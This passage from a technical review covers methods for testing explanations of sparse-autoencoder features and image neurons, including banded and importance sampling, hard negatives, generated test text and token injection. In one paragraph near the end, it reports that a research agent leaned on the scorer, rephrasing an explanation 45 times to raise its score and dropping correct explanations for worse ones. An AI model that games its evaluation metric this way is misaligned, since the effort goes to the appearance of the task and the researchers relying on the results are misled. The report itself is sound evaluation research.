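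Researchers knew that strong activations could mislead before they had language models to write explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, by reading the sentences that activated them most. A neuron, or a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, could seem to encode a single, simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. The researchers attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

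Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on a network comes from its strongest activations. They took ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, and set one neuron at a time to zero on 50,000 test images. For each image, they averaged the resulting changes in accuracy and in loss (a measure of prediction error), each as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of these effects, starting with the highest activation.

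| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% |

One well-known explainer for image neurons uses only the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Each contributes about nine times as much to the neuron's effect as an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of it. A neuron can also respond to a different concept at weaker activations. Neuron 136 in the last layer responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so an explanation such as "snow sports" would pass a test on the strongest images and fail on images with weaker activations.

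These percentages do not carry over to SAE features. An image neuron typically responds at least a little to most images, whereas an SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text. Setting the feature to zero therefore has an effect only on the windows where it fires, and the strongest 15 of those may account for a much larger share of the total effect.

The weaker firing windows still matter for SAE features. Paulo and colleagues wrote explanations from the strongest examples alone and tested them on ten windows from each tenth of the activation range, plus 100 silent ones. These explanations ruled out silent windows better than those written from the whole range, but recognised fewer of the firing windows. Accuracy fell towards the lower tenths for both kinds of explanation, and faster for those written from the strongest examples, which a test on only the strongest windows would have missed.

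### Choosing a corpus

Bands cover the activation range within one corpus, but no band will include a pattern that the corpus lacks. Van der Ben and colleagues scored SAE features on 10,000 short sequences from each of four corpora: the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, and computer code. The average detection score for the smaller of their two models varied little across corpora, from 0.655 to 0.688, but scores for individual features varied a lot. Stable differences between features accounted for only 15% of the variance in detection scores on the smaller model and 41% on the larger one.

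Some of this instability may be real, since a feature that has one clear meaning in prose and another in code ought to score differently on the two. That would not explain the gap between the Pile and C4, where the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each corpus overlapped less than they would by chance. Scores also vary between random samples from the same corpus, so the kind of text accounts for only part of the instability.

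The corpus also determines which features researchers can test. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary never fired. The figure fell to 1% when they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the text used to train the SAE, and to 5% when they kept the original corpus but ran the model on passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256. Some features seem to depend on text further back. The 32-token windows used for explaining and scoring may be too short to show what these features respond to, and the researchers expect their pipeline to describe them poorly.

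Test windows should also be separate from the text that the explainer saw, or an explanation can score well by describing incidental details of the examples it was based on. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits its data by article, with about 500,000 tokens for explaining and another 500,000 for testing. This is safer than splitting windows at random, since two windows from one article often share names and phrases.

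### Banded sampling in a text detector

Banded sampling is now common, and a recent application shows that it fixes some problems but not others. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector for machine-written text whose decisions people can inspect. It adds up the contributions of SAE features and shows each feature's explanation. One version, trained on academic peer reviews, counts the word "thorough" as a sign of machine writing. People contesting a decision rely on these explanations, so the researchers keep only features whose explanations score above a threshold, often 0.7.

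To explain a feature, they sort the documents by the feature's highest activation in each and divide them into bands, with a separate group for documents in which the feature does not activate. They draw ten documents spread across these groups, crop each to a short passage around the token with the highest activation, and mark the tokens on which the feature is most active. A small Gemini model then writes an explanation of up to 20 words.

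Validation uses 50 documents drawn in the same way. The Gemini model receives the explanation and the marked passages and predicts which group each document came from. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true groups. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations scores lower on this test, because the model tends to place weakly firing documents in the silent group. With only 50 documents, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a rough 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.82, so many features near the score cut-off could fall on the other side of it with different documents.

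Bands do not help with explanations that are too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the corpus never has "Tom" in any other context, the explanation will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score. Even if the corpus has "Tom" in other contexts, the documents where the feature does not fire are picked at random and have a random token marked, which will rarely be "Tom".

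They also checked informally how common the problem was. For a subset of features, they had language models turn each explanation into a text-search pattern, then compared the matches with the feature's activations. About half of the explanations were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Search patterns work best for features tied to particular words or punctuation, so this result is weaker evidence about features for more abstract concepts.

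### Importance sampling

Windows where the feature fires are easy to sample well because the recorded activations show where they are. Silent windows that fit the explanation are harder to find because we have to judge a window to know whether it fits. Importance sampling addresses this by oversampling windows that are likely to be informative and giving each of them a smaller weight.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, developed a version for image neurons, with paid raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk as judges. They wanted the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the explained concept over all 50,000 images in a test set. Write aᵢ for the activation on image i, and cᵢ for whether the concept is present (1 or 0). Put a bar over each to show that it has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard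 deviation of 1. The correlation is then an average over all N images:

ρ = (1/N) Σ hᵢ, with hᵢ = āᵢ c̄ᵢ.

The activations are known for every image, but a rater must supply each label cᵢ. Under uniform sampling, every image has the same chance p = 1/N of being chosen on each draw. If one image in a thousand contains the concept, a uniform sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including no such image. All the labels would then be zero, and the correlation could not be computed.

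Now suppose the researcher draws image i with some other probability qᵢ, and multiplies its contribution by p/qᵢ. The expected value does not change:

Σ qᵢ (p/qᵢ) hᵢ = Σ p hᵢ = ρ.

This works for any choice of q that gives every relevant image some chance. The choice affects only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The variance of one weighted draw is

Σ qᵢ (p hᵢ/qᵢ)² − ρ².

Only the first term depends on q. It is an average of squares, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so

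Σ qᵢ (p hᵢ/qᵢ)² ≥ (Σ p |hᵢ|)².

The two sides are equal when p|hᵢ|/qᵢ is the same for every image, which requires qᵢ to be proportional to p|hᵢ|. The best sampling plan therefore draws each image with probability proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation.

There is a catch, which is that hᵢ depends on cᵢ, the label that the raters have yet to supply. Oikarinen and colleagues get around this with a cheap proxy, a rough automatic guess at the label. They use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, and sample with

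qᵢ ∝ |āᵢ c̄ᵢ(SigLIP) + 0.001|.

The small constant gives every image some chance of being drawn, but the sampling can still be very uneven. Suppose SigLIP detects a concept in one image in a thousand. The concept's rescaled value is then about 31.6 for images where SigLIP detects it and −0.03 for the rest. An image with the concept and an activation five standard deviations above the mean has a product of 158. An ordinary image without the concept, with an activation 0.3 standard deviations below the mean, has a product of about 0.01. The first image is about 15,000 times as likely to be drawn, and its label gets about 1/15,000 as much weight.

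The researchers also have to use the weights when they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the labels from the same sample, before computing the correlation. Leaving out the weights would make the concept look far more common than it is.

The researchers tested the method in simulations and in a small study with real raters. In the simulations, they described ResNet-50 neurons with categories from the image collection, so that they knew the true correlation, and flipped some labels at random to imitate mistakes. The study covered five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", with 300 images per neuron and nine raters per image. In both cases, importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Sampling by the square of the activation, without any proxy for the concept, did less well but clearly beat uniform sampling.

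### Pooling raters who make mistakes

The raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept is rare, the images wrongly marked as containing it will far outnumber those correctly marked. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept and one person rates them all, that person will correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500.

Taking the average or the majority of several ratings ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability π that the concept is present and updates it with each rating. For an error rate η and m ratings, of which k are "yes", the updated odds are

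π/(1 − π) × [(1 − η)/η]^(2k − m).

At an error rate of 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds of a match by 6.7 and each "no" divides them by 6.7. If the prior probability of a match is 1%, two "yes" ratings raise it to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would count the image as a certain match.

The method worked best when the researchers took a separate prior for each image from SigLIP. It then needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other methods for a similar error. The full study cost $720 and covered 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image, at $0.004 per rating. The researchers estimated that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the two techniques, about 150 times as much, and that labeling every image with three raters would have cost about $600 for a single pair. The expected error in each correlation was still about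 12%.

A strong prior can outweigh the human ratings. The researchers let the SigLIP prior go as high as 99.9%, and at that level the probability is still 96% after two raters both say "no". This matters for their main result, which compares five explanation methods, because the method that won all four comparisons had used the same SigLIP model to find its explanations. That method also won when the researchers replaced the SigLIP prior with a flat 1%, which makes the result more credible, although SigLIP still helped to choose the images. The second-place method for ResNet-50 did change with the prior. Researchers who want human ratings as an independent check should therefore also report the result with a flat prior.

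The comparison also found that two methods that use language models to write detailed explanations did no better overall than simpler methods. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on the most strongly activating images, which leads to explanations too specific to cover weaker activations.

All the evidence for these savings comes from a single image classifier, ResNet-50. The mathematics also applies to text, but the size of the savings depends on how well the proxy works. For text, the natural proxies are keyword searches, embedding models and small language models. Embedding models do badly on grammatical patterns, as their low score for the "plus" feature showed, so they would be poor proxies for testing explanations such as "'stop' after a negated verb". SAE features are also much rarer than most image concepts. Importance sampling could therefore improve more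 on uniform sampling, but there are also more silent inputs in which the proxy could have missed something.

### An example with four cells

A simpler form of the same idea sorts the windows into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. The following invented example forms four strata from two yes-or-no facts that are easy to get for every window: whether the feature fires, and whether a proxy classifies the window as matching the explanation. The corpus has a million windows, and the feature fires on 1,000 of them. A person judges 50 random windows from each stratum, without error.

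| Cell | Windows | Judged to fit, out of 50 | Windows each label stands for | Estimated windows that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, proxy match | 700 | 48 | 14 | 672 |
| Fires, no proxy match | 300 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Silent, proxy match | 1,300 | 30 | 26 | 780 |
| Silent, no proxy match | 997,700 | 0 | 19,954 | 0 |

An estimated 732 (672 + 60) of the 1,000 windows where the feature fires fit the explanation, so recall is 73%. Another 780 windows fit although the feature does not fire, so precision is 732 / (732 + 780), or 48%. Counting the labels without weights would give a recall of 58 out of 100, or 58%, and a precision of 58 out of 88, or 66%. Both would be wrong because the four cells differ so much in size.

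The recall estimate is reliable because it depends only on the 1,000 firing windows, all of which are known. The choice of windows adds a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The precision estimate also assumes that no windows in the last cell fit the explanation. If one of the 50 windows sampled from that cell had fit, the estimated number of false alarms would have risen by 19,954 and precision would have fallen from 48% to 3%.

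Finding none in 50 does not rule this out. If a share s of the cell fits the explanation, the chance that n random windows include none that fit is (1 − s)ⁿ. The largest share that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − s) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so

s ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n random checks find no positives, the 95% upper limit on the share of positives is about 3/n. For n = 50, the rule gives 6%, and the exact limit is 5.8%. In a cell of 997,700 windows, 5.8% is about 58,000 hidden matches, which would put precision at 732 / (1,512 + 58,000), or just over 1%. The same 200 labels therefore fit both an explanation that, when it predicts firing, is right half the time and one that is almost always wrong.

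More labels in the last cell narrow the range. The next table assumes that they all come back clean and holds the estimates for the other cells fixed.

| Clean labels in the last cell | Upper limit on hidden matches | Lowest precision consistent with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58,000 | 1% |
| 500 | 6,000 | 10% |
| 3,800 | 780 | 32% |
| 20,000 | 150 | 44% |

It takes about 3,800 clean labels to show that the hidden matches number no more than the 780 false alarms already estimated. Dividing the cell further does not avoid the need for this many labels. The researcher could set aside the 10,000 windows that the proxy came closest to accepting and sample them heavily, which is a good way to find matches that the proxy narrowly missed. But they would still need nearly 3,800 clean labels from the remaining 987,700 windows to set the same limit of 780 there.

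No person will judge 3,800 windows for each of thousands of features, but a language model could, for about $0.22 per feature at the 2024 prices for detection with Llama 70B. That is cheap for a few hundred features but comes to about $29,000 for a dictionary of 131,000. The main difficulty is then the model's mistakes. If it wrongly accepts one window in a hundred, it will flag about 38 of the 3,800, and a person would have to check them. If it wrongly rejects some windows that fit, finding none proves less than the rule of three implies, because the rule assumes every label is correct.

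Windows written or selected to refute an explanation can expose a false alarm with far fewer labels. However, their chance of selection is unknown, so researchers cannot weight the results to estimate precision across the corpus.

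## Writing tests that try to refute an explanation

The invented feature fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", so the sentence "wait at the next bus stop" refutes the explanation "the word stop". A reviewer who reads silent windows at random will read about 1,100 before finding a similar sentence, but one who suspects that the explanation is too broad can find the error immediately by searching for "stop" or writing the sentence.

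Targeted tests start from a suspected error in the explanation. The researcher finds or writes inputs on which the feature's activation would differ from what the explanation implies if the error were real, then runs the model and records the activation. Someone still has to judge whether each input fits the explanation, but doesn't have to guess how the feature responds to it.

### Hard negatives

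A hard negative is a window on which the feature does not fire, chosen because it resembles windows on which the feature fires. It is meant to expose explanations that are too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones and found that testing on them exposed biases in existing explanation methods.

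A researcher can also use the dictionary to find test windows, by choosing ones where the feature being tested is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. The two features add nearly the same thing to the model's activations, so an explanation that is slightly too broad for one will often cover windows where only the other fires. This method may work better than sentence similarity for grammatical features, because sentence similarity mostly reflects subject matter and can miss a shared construction.

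A language model can also write hard negatives. In a report on the online forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent (a language model that can call tools) that investigates one feature at a time. For a feature that seemed to respond to recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. The agent also writes matched pairs that differ only in the element under test, such as "don't stop here" and "please stop here".

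Hard negatives can reverse the ranking of two explanations. The table shows the balanced accuracy of a perfect scorer in the invented corpus, using 50 windows where the feature fires, spread over the activation range, and 50 where it doesn't.

| Explanation | Random silent windows | Silent windows containing "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | usually 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

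The result in the last column does not show how often the broad explanation is wrong in ordinary text. If the corpus had only 50 windows with "stop" in other contexts instead of 900, the explanation's precision would be 67% instead of 10%, but the result would be the same.

A hard negative is a counterexample only if it fits the explanation. "Please stop here" counts against "the word stop" but not against "stop after don't", which it does not fit. Hard negatives add little when an explanation already fails on random windows. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that explanations of the 100 most important features in its Pythia-1.4B dictionary had a mean AUROC against random silent windows of only 0.55 with one pairing of explainer and scorer, and 0.67 with the roles swapped.

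Hard negatives might help in writing explanations as well as in testing them. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tried this with features of image models. They showed GPT-4.1 both images that activate a feature and images that do not, then scored its labels by how well they predicted activation on other images. The table gives the F1 scores in percent.

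| Silent images shown to the explainer | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Closest real images (two methods) | 58.6–59.7 | 63.4–64.1 | 61.7–61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Using the closest real images as silent examples gave worse labels than using no silent images. Meissen and colleagues infer that real images differing only in the concept are rare. Generated images helped with faces, where a generator can remove a pair of glasses without changing the rest, but not with concepts such as open water, which have no obvious counterpart. Imperfect negatives probably do less harm in a test, where a window that differs in too many ways is uninformative, than in an explainer's prompt, where it can suggest a wrong boundary.

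### Text written from the explanation

If an explanation is right, text written to fit it should activate the feature. FADE's clarity score uses this idea, and *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a pass-or-fail test. A language model receives only the explanation and writes ten sentences meant to activate the feature strongly. A sentence passes if the feature's activation on any token exceeds half the feature's highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia. The score, called generative accuracy, is the share of sentences that pass.

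Most published explanations do badly on this test. For 300 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 34% of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's default explanations passed, compared with 54% for explanations by GPT-5 and 58% for those by an explainer that He and colleagues trained. In one layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, no method scored above 27%.

In one explanation that failed, GPT-5 described a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report fits that description, but the feature's activation on it was zero. The trained explainer described the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.4.

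The highest value on record for that feature was only 3.0, which shows a weakness in the pass mark. The mark depends on whatever text Neuronpedia happened to process, so a sentence can pass with an activation that is weak compared with what better-chosen text would produce. For other features, a sentence may fail even though the feature fires on it at a third of its maximum. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation is wrong, and not just whether it describes the strongest activations, should also report the share of sentences on which the feature fires at all.

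Like FADE's clarity score, this test catches explanations that are too broad or wrong, but not ones that are too narrow. Training an explainer to do well on the test makes this problem worse. He and colleagues had their explainer write six explanations per feature, had another model write four texts from each, and rewarded the explanation whose best text activated the feature most. As they raised the number of candidate explanations from two to ten, generative accuracy rose steadily, but the explanations became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. They attribute this decline to a preference for narrower explanations.

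### Text that resembles the activating examples

When text written from an explanation fails to activate a feature, the problem may be the feature rather than the explanation. A feature whose strongest examples all mention harmful requests might still fail to activate on most harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this without using an explanation.

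They run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 snippets on which the feature fires, ten from the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones. Each snippet contains the firing token and ten tokens on each side. GPT-4.1-mini reads the snippets and writes ten new texts like them, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. When the researchers added a machine-written explanation to the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

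They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the finding as applying to the majority of features, which these figures don't support. Still, the 82 features score well on the usual measure but fail to fire on at least half of the texts that closely resemble their examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider.

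The generated texts might have failed to activate their target features because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human judges a feature's activating snippets and one other text, without saying where that text came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts generated for unrelated features as unrelated or only weakly related.

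Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to account for most failures, but the writer and the judges could both have missed the same subtle cue. For example, a feature might respond to an unusual combination of tokens that readers mistake for a topic. Its sensitivity would then be low because nobody had recognised the pattern, and a better explanation could exist.

Taken together, the two kinds of generated text help to locate the fault.

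| Text written from the explanation | Text resembling the examples | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activates the feature | Activates the feature | No fault found, though the explanation may be too narrow |
| Does not | Activates the feature | The explanation is too broad or wrong |
| Activates the feature | Does not | The explanation captures a condition that the imitations missed |
| Does not | Does not | The feature is unreliable, or its real pattern has gone unnoticed |

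The results cover only features that are fairly common and respond to nearby text. Each included feature had at least 15 activating examples and still fired on at least 90% of them after trimming. These conditions excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionary. Features that are rare or depend on distant context need a different test.

### Token injection and paraphrase

A feature explained as "multi-step reasoning" may respond only to phrases such as "wait", "first" and "I need to", which are common in text where a model reasons step by step. Such a feature would still separate reasoning from other text quite well. To check whether the feature responds to the reasoning or the phrases, a tester can put the phrases in text that contains no reasoning, or keep the reasoning and change the phrases.

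Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, begin with a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to respond to cue words. They model activations on reasoning text as a fixed cue of size a in one direction, plus a variable part of size b spread over many others. An SAE that minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of its feature activations shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and drops any smaller than λ/2. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. If the variable part is spread over 1,600 directions, its typical size in each is 1/√1600 = 0.025, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and the SAE keeps less than 0.01% of that part's energy. The model leaves out most of how SAEs are trained, so it shows that the penalty can favour cues but not that it does so in practice.

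The experiments cover 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of seven model layers with each of two collections of worked reasoning. The layers come from two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. Six more configurations use older models, and two rank the candidates differently. For each main configuration, the researchers cut 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts to 64 tokens each and record each feature's highest activation in each text. They rank the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and keep the top 100 as candidates.

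For each candidate, they find the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation and insert a few into ordinary text. They do this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, or inserting two two-token phrases. They then compare 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classify the feature by the largest of the eight effects. The last column adds up the results for the 14 main configurations.

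| Class | Cohen's d after injection | Significance | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or p ≥ 0.05 | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each main configuration fell into one of the three token-driven classes. The lowest class requires only a small effect, a Cohen's d of 0.2. If activations followed a normal distribution, a random altered text would then activate the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. At the top class's threshold of 0.8, it would do so 71% of the time. The 44% of candidates in the top class is therefore the better measure of how many respond strongly to a few words.

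Even if inserting tokens clearly raises a feature's activation, it may not reproduce the feature's usual behaviour on reasoning text. In one layer of the larger Gemma model, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning text. Insertion therefore closed nearly all of the gap in means but only about a third of the gap in medians, so something besides those tokens contributes to the activation in typical cases. A tester should also insert unrelated tokens in the same places, since any change to the text could affect the activation.

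The context-dependent features went on to a harder test, with up to 20 drawn at random per configuration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro saw each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, and proposed a pattern. In each round it then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning of an activating passage in different words. With M as the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, the thresholds were:

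- false positive: a text without reasoning, with an activation above 0.5M;
- false negative: a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning, with an activation below 0.05M.

The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three valid examples of each kind. Gemini then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. It found none among the 248 features in the main configurations or the 117 tested in the three older models.

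One of these features fired on passages that divide sweets among children or bananas among friends. Gemini proposed that it detects a first-person speaker announcing the next step. The feature fired strongly on text about checking whether car tyres need air, and hardly at all on a paraphrase that divided the bananas without an "I". This is good evidence that the wording matters. It is less clear whether the tyre text counts as a false positive, since working out which tyre looks low is arguably simple reasoning. Gemini wrote the texts and gave the final verdict, so a human check of whether texts like this one involve reasoning would strengthen the result.

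### What a few counterexamples establish

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature strictly, as one that responds to reasoning however it is phrased and does not respond to typical reasoning phrases alone. A few valid exceptions are enough to refute the claim that a feature meets this definition. The search stops at three exceptions of each kind and does not count how many exist, so it cannot refute the weaker claim that a feature fires mostly on reasoning.

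Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 windows of natural text, of which 9,900 contain reasoning. A capable writer could still compose three texts without reasoning that make it fire, about packing china or cleaning a microwave. The writer could produce the same three texts if only 100 of the windows contained reasoning and the other 9,900 were about household chores. The explanation "reasoning" would have a precision of 99% in the first case and 1% in the second.

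Of the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, 75% met the stopping rule within two rounds. For each of these, Gemini wrote at least three false positives and three false negatives in at most ten attempts at each. So exceptions were easy to write once Gemini had a hypothesis, which supports its descriptions over the label "reasoning". To learn how common the exceptions are, a researcher would have to search natural text for the same pattern, such as first-person instructions for practical tasks, and weight the results by the sampling rates.

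A positive control would also help to interpret a score of 0 out of 248. The researcher would run the same search on features with known triggers and correct explanations. If many of those failed too, the criteria would be too strict to separate good explanations from bad ones. The finding also covers only candidates that researchers picked because they respond differently to reasoning text. It does not rule out reasoning that is spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues note.

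### Agents that revise after each failure

A failed test often shows how to improve the explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate this process with InterpAgent. The system starts from an ordinary explanation, writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and measures the activations. It then scores the explanation on seven measures and proposes revisions based on the weakest. With GPT-4o mini, four rounds cost about $0.006 per feature, which is 34 times as much as a single explanation but only about $800 for a dictionary of 131,000 features.

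In one case, the original explanation was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised versions identified informal French, which the original had missed. But the tests were noisy. Two nearly identical revisions, both about informal French in discussions of technology, had Cohen's d values of 2.53 and −0.72. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the inputs written to test each version.

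The loop can correct a bad explanation, as the French example shows, but the overall win rates are not evidence that it improves the typical one. Each feature had one original explanation and four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, the original therefore ranked first more often than an average revision.

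Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with EleutherAI's standard pipeline on 27 features. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature but scored lower, averaging 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8% for the standard pipeline. It could write inputs designed to refute its own hypothesis, but it could also call the scorer during the investigation, and it came to rely on the scorer. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests and then rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without investigating further. In several runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several ways of writing explanations and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and the standard pipeline.

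### Fresh items for the final test

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if no explanation improves. Suppose five explanations each predict 75% of inputs correctly, and each is tested on its own set of 24 inputs. The best of the five will score about 85% on average. Revising an explanation to fit particular failures adds to the problem, because the new wording may cover only those inputs.

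Revision can also replace one error with another. An agent that starts with the explanation "the word stop" might change it to "stop as a verb" after seeing the bus stop sentence. "Please stop here" refutes that too, so the agent settles on "stop after don't". No hard negative will refute this version. New sentences written from it won't either, because they will all contain "don't". Only a recorded firing window with "won't stop" can show that the explanation has become too narrow.

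The final test should therefore take place after the wording is fixed, on inputs that played no part in writing or choosing it. It needs both firing windows from the whole activation range and hard negatives, all from articles that neither the explainer nor the agent has seen. Any generated inputs should also be new, preferably from a different model or at least a different prompt. He and colleagues take some of these precautions. They use separate prompts for training and evaluation, and they test on features left out of training. If an explanation fails and somebody revises it, the failed items become part of its development, so the next version needs a fresh set.

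## Testing whether an explanation singles out one feature and predicts its effect

An explanation that passes a final test on fresh firing windows and hard negatives predicts well when its feature fires. It may still fit dozens of other features equally well, and it may not reliably predict what happens when someone amplifies or removes the feature.

### Features that share a label

McCann counted how often labels repeat among the 722 expert-labeled features mentioned earlier, which come from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features have only 235 distinct labels, and 101 of them are labeled "plural nouns". 593 features (82.1%) share their label with at least one other feature, and 291 (40.3%) share it with nine or more. The average is 3.07 features per label, but this understates how much repetition a user would encounter, because more than half of the labels occur only once.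 For a feature picked at random, the expected number of features with its label is at least 20.

McCann also measures the ambiguity in bits, which are roughly the yes-or-no questions needed to identify a feature. Without a label, picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits. The average over all N features is

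Σ (n/N) log₂ n = 2.85 bits,

where the sum runs over the distinct labels. The labels therefore supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The remaining uncertainty is like that of choosing among seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 bits, about a third of it.

These figures probably do not apply to a whole dictionary. The labels come from Sparse Feature Circuits, which traced the features behind particular grammatical behaviours, and 13 of the 15 most common labels contain the word "singular" or "plural". A random draw of features would cover more subjects. However, McCann counts only exact repeats, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) are separate labels. McCann expects machine-written explanations to repeat even more, but has not measured this. These explanations are often longer than the expert labels, which average three words,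 so exact repeats may be rarer even when the meanings overlap.

Some repeats are also harmless. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. If a model represents whether a noun is plural in several layers, each layer's dictionary may have a feature for it, and "plural nouns" may be the right label for all of them. Adding the layer to each label would distinguish these features.

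Repeated labels are harder to justify within one dictionary. All ten features labelled "she" come from the same component of the same layer. Either the SAE has split one pattern among several features, or the labels leave out what distinguishes them. The experts' notes suggest that such omissions are common. According to the notes, some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, some in scientific text and some mainly on objects of prepositions. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". A pipeline that keeps only the label would lose these qualifications.

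### Scoring how well an explanation separates similar features

Detection scoring uses an explanation and a record of where one feature fires. McCann proves that two features with the same explanation and the same firing record must get the same score, which follows directly from the definition. In practice, features that fire on different windows matter more. Suppose the dictionary with the invented "stop" feature also has one that fires on "bus stop" and "tram stop", and the explainer labels both features "the word stop". This explanation will score close to 1 for each feature against random silent windows.

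Detection is better at catching an overly broad label when the label describes something common. Most 32-token windows of English contain a plural noun, so the label "plural nouns" would score badly for a feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether an explanation separates a feature from similar ones:

1. Record where every feature fires in a reference corpus.
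2. Find the k features most similar to the one under test. The measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the IoU of the two features' firing windows.
3. For each of these neighbours, draw m pairs of windows. One window in each pair activates only the tested feature, and the other activates only the neighbour.
4. Give a language model the explanation and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each window.
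5. Compute the share of pairs in which the tested feature's window gets the higher probability.

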